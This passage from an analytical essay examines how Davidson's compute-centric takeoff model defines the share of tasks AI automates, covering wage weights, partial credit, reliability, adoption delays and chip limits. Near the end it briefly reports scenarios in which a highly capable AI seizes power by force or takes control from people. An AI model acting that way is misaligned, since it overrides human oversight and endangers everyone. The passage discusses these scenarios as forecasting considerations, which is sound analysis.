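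He isn't entirely consistent about the date. His main definition uses 2020, a footnote on the model's equal shares uses 2021, and his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses 2022. He estimates that AI could do less than 1 percent of tasks in those years, so the choice of year makes a negligible difference.

### A proposal to change the base year

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work suggested repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010, which could test how much the results depend on the base year. The reviewer's example was machine translation, which may have a low economic value today because it has become so cheap and reliable. Similar results with the older weights would suggest that the base year is not very important. The reviewer listed this among several ways of validating the model and was "not in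 love with" any of them.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the test. Davidson's appendix on task weights doesn't report a result. The instructions for the public code, Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, explain how to vary the model's parameters one at a time or run a Monte Carlo analysis, but describe no analysis that changes the base year.

The test would take more work than changing a setting, because the FTM contains no real tasks to reweight. Someone would have to estimate what AI could do, measured by wages in 2000, then convert the effective FLOP gap, the wake-up threshold and the filter to the same measure.

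For a rough estimate, suppose that the tasks AI could already do when Davidson built the model accounted for 3 percent of pay in 2000 but 1 percent in 2020, and that all other tasks kept the same pay relative to each other. AI would then reach 20 percent of tasks weighted by 2000 pay when it reached 18.4 percent weighted by 2020 pay. On the best-guess curve, the difference is 0.14 OOM, or two to three months at 0.7 OOM a year.

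Leaving the thresholds unconverted would cause more problems. With 2000 weights, AI's true starting share would be 3 percent, so a filter that kept its 1 percent limit would reject the simulations that matched reality. The 6 percent wake-up threshold would equal only 4 percent with 2020 weights, so investors in the model would respond earlier.

### New tasks

Fixing the weights at their 2020 values gives zero weight to any task that didn't exist then. One objection in Davidson's appendix is that the economy keeps creating new tasks, so AI that can do everything people did in 2020 may not be able to do everything they do later.

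Suppose that an eleventh task, which needs 10^37 effective FLOP, appears in year 8 of the ten-task example. The automation share measured on the original ten tasks still reaches 100 percent in year 12, but people keep working on the new task until year 14.

Davidson thinks the objection "has some force" and offers what he calls a dodge. In the FTM, tasks that AI can't yet do become more important as the others become abundant. An apparently new task might be a new use of one of these old tasks, and would then add to their growing importance. Anyone who expects many new tasks that AI can't do could lower rho, which makes automated tasks lose importance faster. They should also set the effective compute needed for full automation high enough to cover the new tasks.

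This reply has some merit. Davidson defines tasks as the smallest steps in a piece of work, and a new occupation probably combines many steps that people already do, such as reading, comparing and explaining. The reply is also stronger over short periods. If takeoff takes 5 years, few new tasks can appear during it, though more could appear in the two decades between 2020 and full automation.

But lowering rho is a poor way to represent the addition of new tasks. Restrepo (2025), a review of task-based economic models, treats automation and the creation of new tasks as separate kinds of technological change, with different effects on productivity and labour demand. Rho describes how well existing tasks can replace each other. Changing it from -0.5 to -1 would reduce the automated half's share of income from 9 to 1 percent in the earlier calculation. It would also halve the maximum output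 gain from automating half of all tasks, from 8 times to 4 times. Adding new tasks would not necessarily produce these two changes together.

Raising the requirement for full automation has a different problem. The tasks that exist at the end of takeoff depend on how long it lasts, so a user would have to forecast the length of takeoff, which the model is supposed to predict, in order to choose the input. Davidson doesn't think the workaround solves everything, and worries that treating the list of tasks as fixed may cause other errors. He says the objection makes him find the percentage of cognitive tasks less useful and meaningful.

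### New workflows

AI could also create value through new ways of working instead of taking over people's existing tasks. The reviewer who proposed changing the base year asked how hard it would be for the FTM to include kinds of cognitive work that people couldn't do at all. Nobody earned anything from such work in 2020, so it has no wage weight.

Davidson replies that the FTM already lets AI do far more of an automated task than people ever did. A seemingly new workflow could be a new use for this extra output. For example, if cheap translation lets a small company answer customers in thirty languages, the model can represent this as much more translation. Anyone who expects a large effect should raise rho, which makes the extra output worth more.

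The reply works for cases like translation, where only the quantity of the task changes. It works less well when AI changes which tasks a business needs. In work on how AI automates linked tasks, Demirer argues that the larger and longer-lasting effects will probably come from reorganising production, including the design of jobs and the mix of skills they need. Standard models leave this out because they represent production as a set of independent tasks.

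Reorganisation could make the fixed list understate automation, the opposite of the error that new tasks can cause. Suppose the hardest task in the ten-task example is preparing a monthly report for head office, and in year 10 a company gives head office direct access to the data instead. No one needs the report any more, so AI can do all the remaining work in year 10. On the original list, full automation still doesn't come until year 12.

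Davidson's two adjustments also conflict, because new tasks are a reason to lower rho and new workflows are a reason to raise it. Someone who expects plenty of both might leave rho at -0.5 and get the same results from the model as someone who expects neither. The actual effects need not cancel out, since new tasks can delay the end of human work while new workflows can bring it forward.

Workflows also affect how hard each task is to automate. When a company automates one step, it has often standardised the inputs to the next, so less capable AI can do that step too. The FTM leaves this out, because each task has a fixed requirement however much of the surrounding work AI already does. Davidson accepts the criticism and thinks a better model would let the requirements fall over time. He expects this would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. In a fast takeoff, AI would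 have to do the last tasks before companies had time to reorganise the work around them, while in a slow one, automation would spread gradually and make the remaining tasks easier to automate.

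## What changes when a half-automated task counts as half?

The calculations so far have treated each task as something that AI either can or can't do. Many tasks pass through a stage in which AI can do part of them, and the binary and fractional rules count that stage differently. As before, w_i is the weight of task i. Let f_i(t) be the fraction of the task that AI can do at time t, from 0 to 1. Then

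binary share = the sum of w_i over all tasks with f_i(t) = 1

fractional share = the sum of w_i × f_i(t) over all tasks

If three tasks have equal weights and AI can do all of the first, half of the second and none of the third, the binary share is 33 percent and the fractional share is 50 percent.

The fractional share is always at least as high as the share that counts only fully automated tasks, because it adds credit for unfinished ones. Both shares reach 100 percent at the same time, when AI can do all of the last task. Applying partial credit to the results of a finished simulation can therefore make the 20 percent date earlier, which lengthens takeoff by the same amount, but it can't change the date of full automation.

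### Subtasks and jobs

Davidson avoids the choice by counting only the smallest steps in a piece of work. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he explains that he therefore doesn't have to consider AI that can do only part of a larger task, such as proofreading a document or giving medical advice.

With tasks this small, a binary rule for subtasks gives the same result as a fractional rule for jobs. For example, a job might account for 10 percent of all pay and consist of five equally paid subtasks, of which AI can do two. Under the binary rule, those two subtasks add 4 percentage points to the automation share. If the job counts as a single unit, it adds 4 points under the fractional rule and nothing under the binary rule. AI could therefore reach 20 percent automation in the FTM without being able to do any job from start to finish.

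A summary can easily change this definition. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review of Davidson's work describes the starting point as AI that can do "20% of all human jobs (weighted by economic value)" and later as 20 percent of jobs, without the weighting. One of its arguments makes sense only for whole jobs. Alexander suggests that people of low intelligence can perhaps do 20 percent of jobs, so AI as capable as they are might reach the starting point. He then doubts the comparison because AI can already do things those people can't, such as write coherent essays.

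The two readings can differ greatly. Suppose every job has ten equally paid subtasks, and AI's ability to do one is independent of its ability to do the others. If AI can do a fraction p of all subtasks, it can do p^10 of all jobs from start to finish. An AI that can do half of the subtasks can therefore do about one job in a thousand. To do 20 percent of jobs, it needs to do 85 percent of subtasks. On the FTM's best-guess curve, this takes 10^35.3 effective FLOP, which leaves only 0.7 OOMs until full automation, instead of 4.

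This calculation probably overstates the difference, because the subtasks of a real job often require similar abilities. AI would then fully automate some jobs early and others late, and would reach 20 percent of jobs before it could do 85 percent of subtasks.

### Partial credit in the ten-task example

In the ten-task example, if the share of each task that AI can do rises linearly from zero to 100% over the four years before the task's date, AI can do a quarter of the task three years before that date and half of it two years before.

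| Weights | 20 percent date, binary rule | 20 percent date, fractional rule | Takeoff time, binary rule | Takeoff time, fractional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | year 2 | year 1 | 10 years | 11 years |
| Low-paid tasks first | year 5 | year 3.4 | 7 years | 8.6 years |
| High-paid tasks first | year 0 | 0.9 years before year 0 | 12 years | 12.9 years |

In year 1, AI can do all of task 1, three quarters of task 2 and a quarter of task 3. With equal weights, these add up to two tasks out of ten, or 20 percent.

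When every task takes four years to become doable, a quicker way to calculate the fractional share at any moment is to average the binary share over the next four years. Between year 1 and year 5, the binary share is 10 percent for one year, 20 percent for two years and 30 percent for one year. The fractional share at year 1 is therefore 20 percent, the same result as before.

If the binary share rose in a straight line, the fractional share would run two years ahead of it, which is half the time each task takes. With equal weights, the fractional share reaches 20 percent only one year before the binary share, because the first few tasks are two years apart and AI is partway through just two of them in year 1. If AI takes over low-paid tasks first, the share reaches 20 percent when AI is finishing a task every year. In year 3.4 AI is partway through four tasks, all with more weight than the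 two it has finished, so the fractional share is 1.6 years ahead of the binary share in reaching 20 percent.

The shift therefore depends on how much work is partly automated when the share approaches 20 percent. If AI fully automated each task before making any progress on the next, the two shares would differ by at most the weight of one task. At the other extreme, AI might automate all ten tasks at the same steady rate, from 0 percent in year 0 to 100 percent in year 12. The fractional share would then pass 20 percent in year 2.4, while the binary share would stay at zero until it jumped to 100 percent in year 12. Takeoff would last 9.6 years under the fractional rule and no time under the binary rule.

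The same shortcut works on the FTM's best-guess curve, with effective compute in place of years. If each task becomes doable gradually over the last OOM before its requirement, partial credit brings the 20 percent mark forward by 0.55 OOM, or about nine months at 0.7 OOMs a year. If tasks take two OOMs to become doable, the mark comes 1.1 OOMs earlier, which is about 19 months. Davidson's best-guess takeoff would lengthen from 5 years to 5.8 years in the first case and 6.6 years in the second.

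Recalibrating with partial credit would also change when investors wake up. If the ten tasks in the example have equal weights, automation passes the FTM's 6 percent threshold in year 0 under the binary rule and 1.8 years earlier under the fractional rule. Using the earlier date makes sense only if investors would see much value in AI that can do half of a task.

### When half a task is no use

Davidson argues that they often would not. His example is giving a presentation, which involves learning about the topic, planning, writing, checking for errors and delivering the talk. An AI system might be able to write the presentation from a plan, but only if someone first puts the plan in a suitable format. If this is too much trouble, a company may get little use from AI until it can do nearly the whole task. Many high-level tasks also share subtasks, so AI may become able to do most of them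 at about the same time.

He illustrates this with a toy case. There are 100 subtasks, and each high-level task needs 90 of them. A company can't automate any part of a high-level task until AI can do 80 of its 90 subtasks. AI becomes able to do the subtasks one by one in random order. If each high-level task needs a random 90 of the 100, the expected results are as follows:

| Subtasks AI can do | High-level tasks that companies can at least partly automate | High-level tasks that companies can fully automate |
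|---|---|---|
| 79 | 0% | 0% |
| 87 | 12% | 0% |
| 88 | 34% | 0% |
| 89 | 71% | 0% |
| 90 | 100% | 0% |
| 98 | 100% | 1% |
| 99 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Partial automation begins for every high-level task within a span of 11 subtasks, from the 80th to the 90th. When AI can do only 79 subtasks, it can't do 80 of the 90 that a high-level task needs. Once it can do 90, only ten are missing, so it can do at least 80 of the 90 for every high-level task. Full automation is even more concentrated, because nine out of ten high-level tasks can't be fully automated until AI can do the last subtask.

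Counting a subtask only where companies can use AI for it narrows the effective FLOP gap. If every subtask counts as soon as AI can do it, the share reaches 20 percent at the 20th subtask. Under the stricter definition, the share doesn't pass 20 percent until the 88th. On the FTM's best-guess curve, AI can do 88 percent of subtasks about half an OOM before full automation, so the gap would shrink from 4 OOMs to about 0.5. This is only an illustration, since Davidson's estimate of 4 OOMs already includes some allowance for the problem. He gave the argument a weight of 4 out of 5, more than he gave the comparisons with brain size, and concluded that it makes the gap smaller, but he didn't say by how much.

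The FTM uses a binary rule for subtasks, but whether a subtask passes depends partly on the work around it. Davidson's definition of automation makes this effect stronger because it allows companies only a year to adjust. He notes that companies would have much more time to rearrange their work if crossing the gap took many decades, but his model suggests that crossing even a large gap would take less than 20 years.

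The result of the toy case depends heavily on the requirement that AI be able to do 80 of the 90 subtasks before companies can use it. If 45 were enough, partial automation would begin at around the 50th subtask, and the gap would be about 2.3 OOMs.

This requirement would probably fall as companies standardised their work around AI, and Davidson expects this effect to make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. A variation on the ten-task example shows why slow takeoffs would change most. In this version, the requirements of all unfinished tasks fall by 0.1 OOM a year after the 20 percent mark. If effective compute grew by 0.5 OOM a year, the remaining 5 OOMs would take 8.3 years instead of 10. If it grew by only 0.2 OOM a year, takeoff would shorten from 25 years to 17. If it grew by 5 OOMs a year, a one-year takeoff would shorten by about a week.

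Very fast takeoffs become less likely only if the original requirements already assume this reorganisation, which a one-year takeoff would leave little time for.

### A score is not a share of the work

The two rules can give very different results when AI is tested on real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard for employees on any task. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent.

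Claude Fable 5.2 automates 0 percent of these tasks under the binary rule, but would automate 82 percent under a fractional rule that used its scores as partial credit. On the FTM's best-guess curve, 0 percent corresponds to 10^30 effective FLOP or less and 82 percent to 10^35.2. These estimates are more than 5 OOMs apart, which is wider than the whole effective FLOP gap, although a few tasks from one organisation are no basis for placing AI on that curve.

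The fractional reading goes wrong because a score isn't a fraction of the task. An earlier round in October covered 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It used a list of things that good work should achieve. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65 percent means the work met 65 percent of the items. They warn that AI may not be 65 percent of the way to automating the tasks, because the items it meets may be the easier ones. For example, AI could suggest promising directions for research but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

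Suppose a task takes a person ten hours and is graded on a list of 20 items. AI meets 13 of them, so it scores 65 percent. If those 13 items account for only four hours of the work, AI has done 40 percent of the task by time. Even 40 percent may be too high, since someone has to spend time finding out which items AI got wrong.

Some items also describe the quality of the whole piece, so nobody can do them as a separate step. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style and still produced a chart too crowded to be clear. One mistake can also ruin work that depends on it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, so its main conclusion would have been wrong even if the rest of the analysis had been perfect.

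The binary result has its own weakness, because a test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always make the binary share look too low. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Counting the task as automated would have raised the binary share above zero.

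Ratings raise a similar problem. Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each of more than sixty AI research tasks, on a scale from 0 to 5. Counting only tasks rated 5 as automated would give a binary share. Averaging the ratings and dividing by 5 would give something like a fractional share, but only if a task rated 3 is 60 percent automated, not just more automated than a task rated 2.

### How reliable does AI have to be?

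The binary rule also needs a pass mark. In the November test, two Claude models met the standard for contractors at analysing a data centre, but not the standard for employees. Whether they count as able to do the task depends on which standard is used.

Reliability can matter as much as quality. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

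The usual score is the percentage of answers that are correct. A stricter score is the chance that four answers, drawn at random from a model's six answers to a question, are all correct. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its usual score on that question is 83 percent, but its stricter score is 33 percent, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers leave out the wrong one. The strictest test requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a group, or 16 in total.

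| Model | One answer correct | Four answers to one question all correct | Sixteen answers to a group all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single answers but by 29.4 points on the strictest test, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. If errors were random, a model with a 91.2 percent chance of getting each answer right would pass that test only 23 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 63 percent of the time because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest test comes from questions that a model always gets wrong, and the other half comes from questions that it sometimes gets right.

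Claude Opus 5.5 would pass 99.3 percent of the groups instead of 63 percent if one correct answer out of 16 were enough, so "AI can do this" may mean quite different things. These percentages are not automation shares, since the questions aren't paid work and Kelly and colleagues selected them because at least one model had failed them.

The strictest standard, answering 16 times without a mistake, may also be too strict for comparing AI with people. Four people answered each original question once, and 90.8 percent of their answers were correct, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of the four got right. Holding AI to the 16-answer standard might exclude work that people are paid to do at a lower standard.

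The right pass mark varies by task. Davidson mentions that driving requires much higher reliability than drafting an email, and he treats this as one reason some tasks need more training computation than others. In his framework, a stricter pass mark therefore raises the effective compute a task requires.

Unlike partial credit, requiring consistent work can move the date of full automation. If consistent work needs an extra 0.5 OOM for every task in the ten-task example, the 20 percent date moves from year 2 to year 3 and full automation from year 12 to year 13, so takeoff still lasts 10 years. If the hardest task needs an extra 1 OOM and the others still need 0.5, full automation comes in year 14 and takeoff lasts 11 years.

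AI can also become more reliable without more training, by reasoning longer before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5.5 do more reasoning before each answer, its score on the strictest test rose from 35.3 to 67.6 percent. The chance of at least one correct answer per group was close to 100 percent at both settings. With a strict pass mark, the automation share therefore depends on how much computation people can devote to each answer, as well as on the size of the largest training run.

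## What changes when AI must be in use, and not merely able?

AI may be able to do a task reliably for years before anyone uses it for that task. Companies first have to fit it into their work, find enough computing power to run it and sometimes wait for a regulator's approval. Depending on how the automation share is defined, the task can count as automated at any point in this process.

### Four criteria

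For example, insurance claim assessment could count as automated by an AI system under any of four criteria, each usually stricter than the one before.

| Criterion | Requirement | Insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | AI could do the task, given any amount of adaptation | The system works if insurers spend five years rebuilding their records |
| Readily perform | Adaptation would be profitable, and organisations could finish it within a year if they made it a priority | An insurer could have the system working profitably by next year |
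| Readily automate | AI can readily perform the task, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it | The available chips could handle every claim in the world |
| In use | AI is doing the task | AI assesses the claims |

The FTM reports dates for both of Davidson's terms, "readily perform" and "readily automate", but its main results (the 20 percent date and takeoff time) use "readily automate". It has no separate date for when AI is in use, because it assumes that AI takes over each task as soon as it can readily automate that task. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson accepts that regulations, resistance from existing businesses or just the effort of installing AI could delay adoption.

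The one-year limit applies to how long organisations would take to adapt if they hurried. A company that could adapt within a year might still wait ten years before starting.

"Readily" also requires adaptation to be profitable, which depends on what AI costs to run. Davidson mostly sets this cost aside. He estimates that renting as much computation as a human brain performs, about 1e15 FLOP per second, cost only about $10 an hour when he wrote. His best guess for AI that can do every cognitive task is 1e16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, or about $100 an hour at the same prices. That is more than most people earn, but in his best-guess scenario prices have two decades to fall. He adds that heavy demand for chips could push prices back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive. In that case, he thinks the date when automation becomes profitable would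 be more meaningful than the date when AI can first do the task.

### When there are too few chips

Developers train an AI system once, but every copy they run needs its own computing power. The chips from a finished training run can be used to run copies, and their number is roughly

number of AIs = FLOP in the training run / (length of the run in seconds × FLOP per second for each AI)

A four-month training run lasts about 1e7 seconds. If full automation requires a training run of 1e36 effective FLOP and each AI needs 1e16 FLOP per second, the same chips could then run 1e36 / (1e7 × 1e16) = 1e13 AIs, or 10 trillion. Davidson gives the same figure. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so the number of chips would hardly limit how much work AIs could take over.

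It matters more when AI is easy to train. If full automation requires 1e31 effective FLOP, the formula gives 100 million AIs. Even if the training run used only a tenth of the world's chips, all the chips together could run just 1 billion AIs. On these assumptions, chips become the limit for the whole economy when the requirement is below about 3e31. This is plausible, since Davidson also ran a version of the Monte Carlo analysis with a median requirement of about 1e31.

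Research employs far fewer people than the whole economy, so replacing them with AI takes fewer chips. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson puts the limit for hardware research at about 1e31, a figure he marked as unconfirmed. For software research, he expects a shortage only if the training requirement is extremely low.

The limit of 3e31 would be too high if AI that takes less computation to train also takes less to run. If a model ten times as large needs 100 times the training computation, a system trained with 1e31 FLOP needs about 1/300 as much computation to run as one trained with 1e36 FLOP. The shortage would then mostly disappear.

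Chips are most likely to run short at the end of takeoff, because people move to whatever work remains. Suppose 100 people work in the ten-task economy, ten on each task. Once AI has taken over nine tasks, all 100 work on the last one, so AI has to replace ten times as many people there as it would have at the start. If replacing them takes until year 14, full automation comes two years after AI can perform the last task, and takeoff lasts 12 years instead of 10.

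A surplus of chips has the opposite effect, because AI often does better when it can run for longer on each task. Davidson suggests that a training run ten times too small might be enough if the AI can run for 100 times as long. He estimates that this tradeoff could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and including it in the FTM makes his best-guess dates about five years earlier. The world could then automate every task before it had an AI that could do them all in an ordinary amount of running time.

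### Delays in the ten-task example

Let t be the year in which AI can readily automate a task and d the delay before people use it for that task. The task then comes into use in year t + d. If the delays don't change which task completes the first 20 percent or which comes last,

takeoff time in use = takeoff time by capability + delay for the last task − delay for the task that completes 20 percent

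The table applies three patterns of delay to the ten-task example with equal weights. In one, every task has a delay of three years. In another, the delay falls from 5.5 years to 1 year, by half a year per task. In the last, it rises from 1 year to 5.5 years in the same steps.

| Task | AI can do it | In use, three-year delay | In use, falling delay | In use, rising delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 0 | year 3 | year 5.5 | year 1 |
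| 2 | year 2 | year 5 | year 7 | year 3.5 |
| 3 | year 4 | year 7 | year 8.5 | year 6 |
| 4 | year 5 | year 8 | year 9 | year 7.5 |
| 5 | year 6 | year 9 | year 9.5 | year 9 |
| 6 | year 7 | year 10 | year 10 | year 10.5 |
| 7 | year 8 | year 11 | year 10.5 | year 12 |
| 8 | year 9 | year 12 | year 11 | year 13.5 |
| 9 | year 10 | year 13 | year 11.5 | year 15 |
| 10 | year 12 | year 15 | year 13 | year 17.5 |
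| **Takeoff time** | **10 years** | **10 years** | **6 years** | **14 years** |

The uniform delay pushes back both the 20 percent date and full automation by three years, so takeoff still lasts 10 years. With falling delays, the 20 percent date moves from year 2 to year 7 but full automation moves only from year 12 to year 13, so takeoff shortens to 6 years. With rising delays, full automation moves much further than the 20 percent date, so takeoff lengthens. In all three cases, AI is in use for half of the tasks by year 9 or 9.5, so we can infer little about takeoff time from the average delay.

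Adoption delays might shorten as AI becomes more capable, because it would need less help. An AI that can follow the same instructions as a new employee doesn't need a specially designed workflow, and it could do some of the installation itself. Delays might lengthen if the last tasks to be automated are in closely regulated professions, or are ones that customers prefer people to do.

A single task can greatly delay full automation. If a law keeps AI out of task 5 for 20 years and there are no other delays, AI does 90 percent of the work from year 12 but doesn't do all of it until year 26. For measuring deployment, 90 percent is therefore a better endpoint for takeoff than 100 percent.

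Companies also adopt AI at different times. Suppose the use of AI for each task spreads at a constant rate from no companies to all of them over six years, so the average delay is still three years. If each task counts toward the automation share in proportion to the fraction of companies using AI for it, the share reaches 20 percent in year 5.75 and 100 percent in year 18. Takeoff takes 12.25 years, compared with 10 when every company adopts AI after exactly three years, because automation isn't complete until the slowest companies adopt AI.

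### Delays also slow AI progress

These examples keep the growth of effective compute fixed, but AI can speed up research only if researchers use it. The FTM's automation curve gives the share of tasks that AI could do, while its production functions depend on the share that AI actually does. The two shares are equal if AI is used for each task as soon as it can do it.

A simplified formula from the *Takeoff speeds report* shows what happens when they differ. It calculates the yearly input to software research as

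I = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI on research, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI does. Taking growth rates gives

g(I) = (1 − f) × g(L) + f × g(C)

Suppose L grows by 25 percent a year and C by 100 percent. If AI does 40 percent of the tasks, research input grows by 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 100 = 55 percent a year. If AI could do 40 percent but laboratories use it for only 10 percent, research input grows by 32.5 percent a year.

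By the same reasoning, Davidson estimates that AI starts to contribute more than the growth in human research effort when it does about 25 percent of research tasks. The figure is probably higher in practice, because the formula leaves out most of the bottlenecks from tasks AI can't do. Delays before that point therefore matter much less than delays later in takeoff.

Davidson's best-guess takeoff lasts 5 years, or 12 with human investment alone, which gives an idea of the total effect. Effective compute grows on average by 0.8 orders of magnitude a year in the first case and 0.33 in the second. If the date of 20 percent automation stayed at 2039, full automation would move from 2044 to 2051.

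Most delays should put takeoff time between these two figures. But it could exceed 12 years, because the slower run still assumes that investors raise their spending quickly after wake-up. They might not keep doing so for a decade if nobody used the results.

A version of the ten-task example shows how much difference a moderate delay might make. Suppose effective compute growth doubles from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year once AI researchers use AI for half of the tasks.

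- With no delay, growth doubles in year 6 and AI can do every task in year 9, so takeoff by capability lasts 7 years.
- With a three-year delay, growth doubles in year 9 and AI can do every task in year 10.5, so takeoff lasts 8.5 years.
- If researchers never use AI, takeoff lasts 10 years.

A uniform delay now lengthens takeoff by a year and a half instead of cancelling out, even when takeoff is measured by what AI can do.

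Davidson says wake-up could come from impressive demonstrations that attract investors, or from revenue that AI companies reinvest. A demonstration only requires AI that can do the work, but companies need customers to earn revenue. If revenue matters more, the 6 percent threshold for wake-up should refer to AI in use, and slow adoption would also delay the rise in spending.

### Why delays in AI research may be short

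Davidson doesn't expect long delays in AI research or chip production. Neither deals directly with the public, so he expects fewer regulations and less resistance from customers who distrust AI. He also thinks competition could limit delays in strategically important fields.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* gives further reasons. AI research is almost entirely cognitive work, much of it is coding, and computers can sometimes check whether code is correct. The AI industry is also probably better placed than almost any other to remove obstacles to using AI, and has more reason to do so.

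If they are right, slow adoption elsewhere would have a limited effect on what AI can do. Hospitals and courts could take decades to adopt AI while laboratories used it immediately, and effective compute would grow almost as fast as in the FTM. The main loss would be the extra economic output that helps pay for chips.

The case is stronger for software than for hardware. Developers can install a better algorithm on existing chips immediately, but a better chip design is no use until the chips are made, which may require a new factory. The *Takeoff speeds report* cites estimates of two to five years to build one. The FTM includes part of this delay by separating the chips made each year from the total stock, and it has an optional lag between designing a chip and starting production. Even so, Davidson thinks AI might be able to do every cognitive task before earlier systems have had much effect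 on hardware.

### Can a narrower gap stand in for a delay?

Davidson partly accounts for delays through the effective FLOP gap. Less capable AI usually needs more adaptation, so the one-year limit raises the requirement for 20 percent automation more than the requirement for full automation. For example, AI trained with 1e31 effective FLOP might be able to do 20 percent of tasks after five years of adaptation, while training AI to do them after only one year might take 1e32. AI that can do everything a human professional can probably needs little adaptation, so the requirement for full automation hardly changes, which makes the gap narrower and takeoff shorter.

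This allows for the time companies need to adapt, but they may take much longer. Davidson notes that better AI could bring the actual delay closer to the time they need.

In the ten-task example with falling delays, AI is in use for 20 percent of tasks in year 7, when effective compute is 10^33.5. Raising the 20 percent requirement to 10^33.5 would imitate this without delays and narrow the gap from 5 OOMs to 2.5. Takeoff would then last 5 years, fairly close to the 6 years with delays.

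The match gets worse when effective compute grows at a different rate:

| Growth of effective compute | Takeoff time with falling delays | Takeoff time with a gap of 2.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 OOM a year | 16 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 OOM a year | 6 years | 5 years |
| 1 OOM a year | 1 year | 2.5 years |

Faster growth shortens the time it takes to cross a gap, but it doesn't shorten a delay of a fixed number of years. A gap chosen to match the delays at one growth rate will therefore be wrong at others, and in the FTM the growth rate changes throughout takeoff.

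*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* raises a more fundamental objection. In some of the FTM's scenarios, better software speeds up software research, which produces still better software, and growth accelerates without limit. The reviewer argues that this can happen only if the delay between improving the software and using it approaches zero. A narrower gap can shorten takeoff, but it can't slow this runaway growth as a delay would.

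For example, suppose software quality starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 50 percent a year, and that the growth rate is proportional to the quality of the software researchers are using. If they always use the latest version, quality doubles in the first year and becomes infinite at the end of the second. If they use a version that is one year old, quality still grows extremely fast but stays finite, reaching about 3 after two years, 10 after three and 150 after four.

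Real software can't become infinitely good in either case, and the FTM reduces the returns to research as software approaches physical limits. The objection still matters around full automation, when Davidson expects software quality to double in a month or less, because a delay of a few months would be long by comparison.

The reviewer finds it plausible that delays will approach zero as AI improves, but thinks Davidson should state and defend this assumption or model the delays directly. As a rough correction, Davidson's own forecast lengthens takeoff by about 30 percent to allow for slow deployment in AI research, slow movement of workers and the work of gathering data. He doesn't include the possibility that developers deliberately hold AI back for more than six months because they fear a catastrophe.

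### Workers who change tasks immediately

The FTM also assumes that when AI takes over a task, the people who did it immediately move to other tasks. This is why automating half of all tasks at least doubles output in the simplified model without capital.

If nobody moved, output wouldn't rise at all until AI did more of the automated tasks than people had done. With Davidson's best guess for rho of -0.5, the possible increases are as follows:

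| Tasks automated | Output if everyone moves | Output if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 to 1.95 times | 1 to 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 to 8 times | 1 to 4 times |

The lower figures apply when AI does only as much work on each task as people do, and the higher figures apply when it does an unlimited amount. If workers don't move to the tasks that remain, output is 20 percent lower at 20 percent automation, and 50 percent lower at 50 percent automation, than if they do.

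In AI research, if workers were slow to move to the tasks that AI can't do, fewer people would be working on those tasks and full automation would come later. Davidson expects this to matter most if AI takes over whole jobs. A programmer who no longer has to write tests can switch to design right away, but a translator whose whole job disappears may need years to retrain. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but all of them in only a few.

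### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", which is how fast AI's abilities improve, from "impact takeoff", which is how fast its effects on the world grow. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he says that impact takeoff is probably more important but harder to forecast.

Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capabilities takeoff. It is slower if AI's abilities improve within a few years but regulations loosen only over decades. It is faster if more capable AI spreads with shorter delays, as in the ten-task example with falling delays. In Davidson's extreme case, regulations prevent AI from having almost any economic effect until an AI that can do every task seizes power by force.

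Davidson expects impact takeoff to be slower overall, but he thinks most of the impact might come suddenly once AI is well beyond human ability. Such AI could remove the remaining delays by speeding up deployment or taking control from people.

Davidson also considers the period from when AI is actually adding $10 trillion a year to the world economy until it could kill everyone if it wanted to. He expects this period to be many years shorter than the FTM predicts, because delays in putting AI to use postpone its start but not its end. In the ten-task example with falling delays, AI is doing 20 percent of the tasks in year 7 and is able to do all of them in year 12. Anyone who waited to see AI in widespread use would have 5 years to prepare, instead of the 10 years between AI being able to do 20 percent of the tasks and being able to do all of them. If every task instead took 11 years to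 come into use, AI would be able to do all of them in year 12, a year before it was doing 20 percent of them.

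## Which automation share decides when growth accelerates?

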